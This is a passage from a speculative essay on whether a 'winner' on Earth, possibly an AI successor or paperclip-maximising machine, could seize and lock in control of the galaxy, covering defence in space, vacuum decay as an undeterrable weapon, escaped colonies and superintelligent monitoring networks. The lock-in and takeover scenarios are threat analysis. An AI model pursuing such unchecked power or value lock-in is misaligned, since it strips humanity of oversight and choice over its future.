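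The Eudaimonians could avoid this by racing just as hard and postponing happiness until they had settled everything. A delay of 200,000 years matters little to a civilisation that will use its stars for billions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses this idea as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Christiano. The assumption is that good agents have no inherent disadvantage in competition, because they can copy whatever works and differ only in how they eventually use what they gain.

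Carlsmith separates two ways competition could ruin the future. In the first, everybody races, burns resources and ends up worse off than if all had gone slowly. Everyone would welcome an agreement to stop, and better technology might make such agreements easier to enforce. In the second, some competitors, the Locusts, want the race itself. A civilisation that wanted to live in a galaxy would hesitate to burn it to make the next journey 1% faster, but the Locusts would do it, and there is nothing to offer them in return for restraint.

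Carlsmith lists other handicaps, such as refusing to lie, protecting frail humans and working to keep one's values from drifting. Preventing drift would burden any winner that tried to lock in its goals, good or bad. He concludes that the best futures would probably require banning locust-like values before they could gain power. He finds the necessary control frightening and is unsure it is possible, because agents may gradually come to value power and growth for their own sake.

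One commenter on the talk gives an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and therefore estimates that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Whoever reaches a star first could protect it with a small part of the star's output. The commenter concedes that the most efficient giant structures might be easy targets, since they cannot dodge. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence would win.

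A strong defence protects settled stars but doesn't help a slow traveller reach empty ones. It does limit how long selection can go on. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, objected that several immortal powers with conflicting values would still compete, so the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life. But natural selection works by replacing some competitors with others. Once every star has an owner that nobody can remove, a power that spreads faster has nowhere left to expand. In the Milky Way, that could happen within a few hundred thousand years.

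### A winner that stays at home

All this assumes that the winner wants the galaxy. In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations would want it. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps expanding, with a "city-state", which stays around one star or a few and tries to use its resources as efficiently as it can. Spreading out slows a civilisation's thinking, because signals take longer to travel between its parts.

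Ćirković's main argument is that a civilisation of machines would have no reason to keep the urge to expand. Living things fill every available space because natural selection favoured those that did, but machines do not pass on genes or compete for mates. Such a civilisation need not run out of energy either. Fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as energy, and the gravity of a burnt-out star could supply at least ten times more. He also argues that large military forces tempt their owners towards tyranny at home, and that wars over occupied stars would make expansion use ruinous amounts of resources.

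His argument is strongest against the assumption that every advanced civilisation must expand, and much weaker as a prediction about one AI successor. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would have reason to take more stars, even without genes driving it to spread. Expanding would be easy as long as the stars were empty. One expander could fill the galaxy even if many others stayed at home, because they would leave it room.

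A winner that stayed home would have to decide whether to let anyone else leave. Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias describes a ban on expansion, which would appeal to rulers because independent colonies could bring back the competition that central rule had suppressed. The ban would put them at a great disadvantage against any expanding civilisation they later met, but Hanson thinks a danger perhaps a billion years away might carry little weight with them. Under such a ban, the winner would control the galaxy only by keeping anyone from settling it, and one escaped ship could end that control.

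### Owners who were there first

Ćirković cites an estimate that the typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If civilisations were common and liked to expand, they should have arrived long ago. He takes their absence as weak evidence that advanced civilisations stay compact and hard to see. If he is right, some stars may already be occupied, and a newcomer that could not beat a prepared defender would have to go around those stars. He also mentions Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire.

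Hanson's later work implies an almost empty galaxy. In a 2022 post reprinted in *Our Future*, he estimates that civilisations which expand and visibly change what they touch appear about once per million galaxies and spread at half the speed of light. He expects we would meet one in roughly a billion years. Ships from Earth travelling at half the speed of light could reach every star in the Milky Way in about 150,000 years, so a winner would have the galaxy to itself long before such a meeting. Carlsmith finds Hanson's reasoning too elaborate and guesses that life is so rare that we may never meet anyone.

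If Hanson is right, other civilisations threaten a winner's control over billions of years, but they don't affect who first settles this galaxy. In his post, a civilisation that could tax its interior and move weapons to the border at 2% of the speed of light might overwhelm its neighbour in the hundred billion years before the expansion of the universe separates clusters of galaxies. Fear of this could lead young civilisations to keep strong central governments and waste most of their resources on arms. The scenario requires several conditions, including that defenders have only a fairly small advantage. The threat of such an attack is one of the few reasons a winner's colonies might have to stay united once they could defend themselves.

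### Weapons without a defence

On the argument so far, many independent stars could coexist because none could gain by attacking another. Vacuum decay would remove that safety. Physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If any region dropped to a lower one, it would expand at nearly the speed of light and, without warning, destroy everything in its path by changing the effective laws of physics.

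In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed physicists, who thought it about as likely as not that vacuum decay is possible in principle, but much less likely that technology could trigger it. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that our vacuum is unstable in this way at about 90%, and the chance that anyone could deliberately set off the decay at about 25%, combining a 10% chance through the Higgs field with a 16% chance through quantum gravity. According to the essay, a civilisation limited to the solar system is very unlikely to manage it. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* treats the risk as more serious, and describes an advanced civilisation reaching extreme collision energies within its own planetary system.

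Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists vacuum decay among ten dangers that might end a civilisation of any size. Others include self-replicating machines built to destroy all life, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone argues that tiny risks add up over time and over independent actors. If a billion independent settlements each had a one in a trillion chance per year of triggering a catastrophe, one would more likely than not happen within 700 years. A single authority with the same yearly risk as one settlement would have about an even chance of lasting 700 billion years.

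Stone thinks the most likely motive for triggering vacuum decay would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale. An attacker with this motive would not care about its own survival, so no threat of retaliation could deter it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk treats vacuum decay separately from ordinary war because it wins nobody any resources. A defence that takes few resources to stop conquest would therefore not protect against vacuum decay.

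These dangers give everyone a reason to want one authority, but they don't make one possible. Stone suggests a network of coordinated superintelligences that watches all activity in the galaxy and acts locally, because orders would take too long to arrive. The network might have to be in place before the first ships left, and only the winner on Earth could install it. This is the best argument that the winner's control might be both necessary and lasting. But the network would have to succeed at every star, and its members could diverge, as in any other government by copies. No one could safely attack a colony that escaped the network and learned to trigger vacuum decay, however weak the colony was.

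In Nautilus, the philosopher Phil Torres argues that settling space could raise the chance of human annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that Torres's Hobbesian picture of colonies at war with no ruler above them is largely flawed, and that delay is the greater risk. The reply seems right if vacuum decay is impossible and defence is strong. But if the colony at any one star could destroy all the others, Torres's worry holds even when most colonies are peaceful.

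### What strong defence preserves

MacAskill relies on two conditions. A single world power could lock in its values because nobody would be left to challenge it, or a strong defence could keep a division of power stable without a single ruler. Between stars, the second condition undermines the first, because strong defence would protect breakaway colonies and early escapees as well as the winner. If attack were easy, the winner could retake rebel stars, but a rebel that armed faster could also take the winner's.

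The winner could lose very little or nearly everything to a rival that escaped early, depending on how soon the winner launched its own ships. Suppose a rival leaves for a star four light years away just before the winner takes control of Earth, and all ships fly directly to their targets at half the speed of light. The rival arrives after eight years, then needs about 35 more to build enough industry to launch ships to the rest of the galaxy.

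| Years from the rival's escape until the winner launches to every star | What the rival ends up with |
|---|---|
| 35 or fewer | One star |
| 43 | About half of the galaxy |
| 51 or more | Nearly everything except the solar system |

A winner that began with the industry of a whole planet should meet the earliest date. It might also burn the settlement with lasers while the settlement was still small. But a winner that first spent half a century securing its power at home, as the idea of lock-in escape velocity might lead it to do, could lose most of the stars to one ship.

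One ruler could control the galaxy for ever only if it wanted the galaxy, found it unoccupied, stopped every early escape and kept its copies faithful at a hundred billion stars. Much less is needed for the first division of the stars to last. Someone has to settle them, and defence has to stay easier than attack. MacAskill notes that on Earth the advantage of defenders has always been temporary, as with castles and trenches, so defence must still have the advantage at technological maturity, when no new weapon can overturn it. Trade or gifts might then change who owns which stars, but the owners would start from the original shares.

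Each party's share of the stars would depend on the rule for handing them out. If whoever reached a star first kept it, the winner on Earth could take nearly all of them. If the winner auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would get them. A winner that merged its rivals' goals with its own, or signed a treaty that AIs enforced, would send out ships that served several parties' goals. If the ships carried exact copies of the winner, its goals might still govern most of the galaxy after millions of years, even though orders from Earth would have arrived too late to matter.
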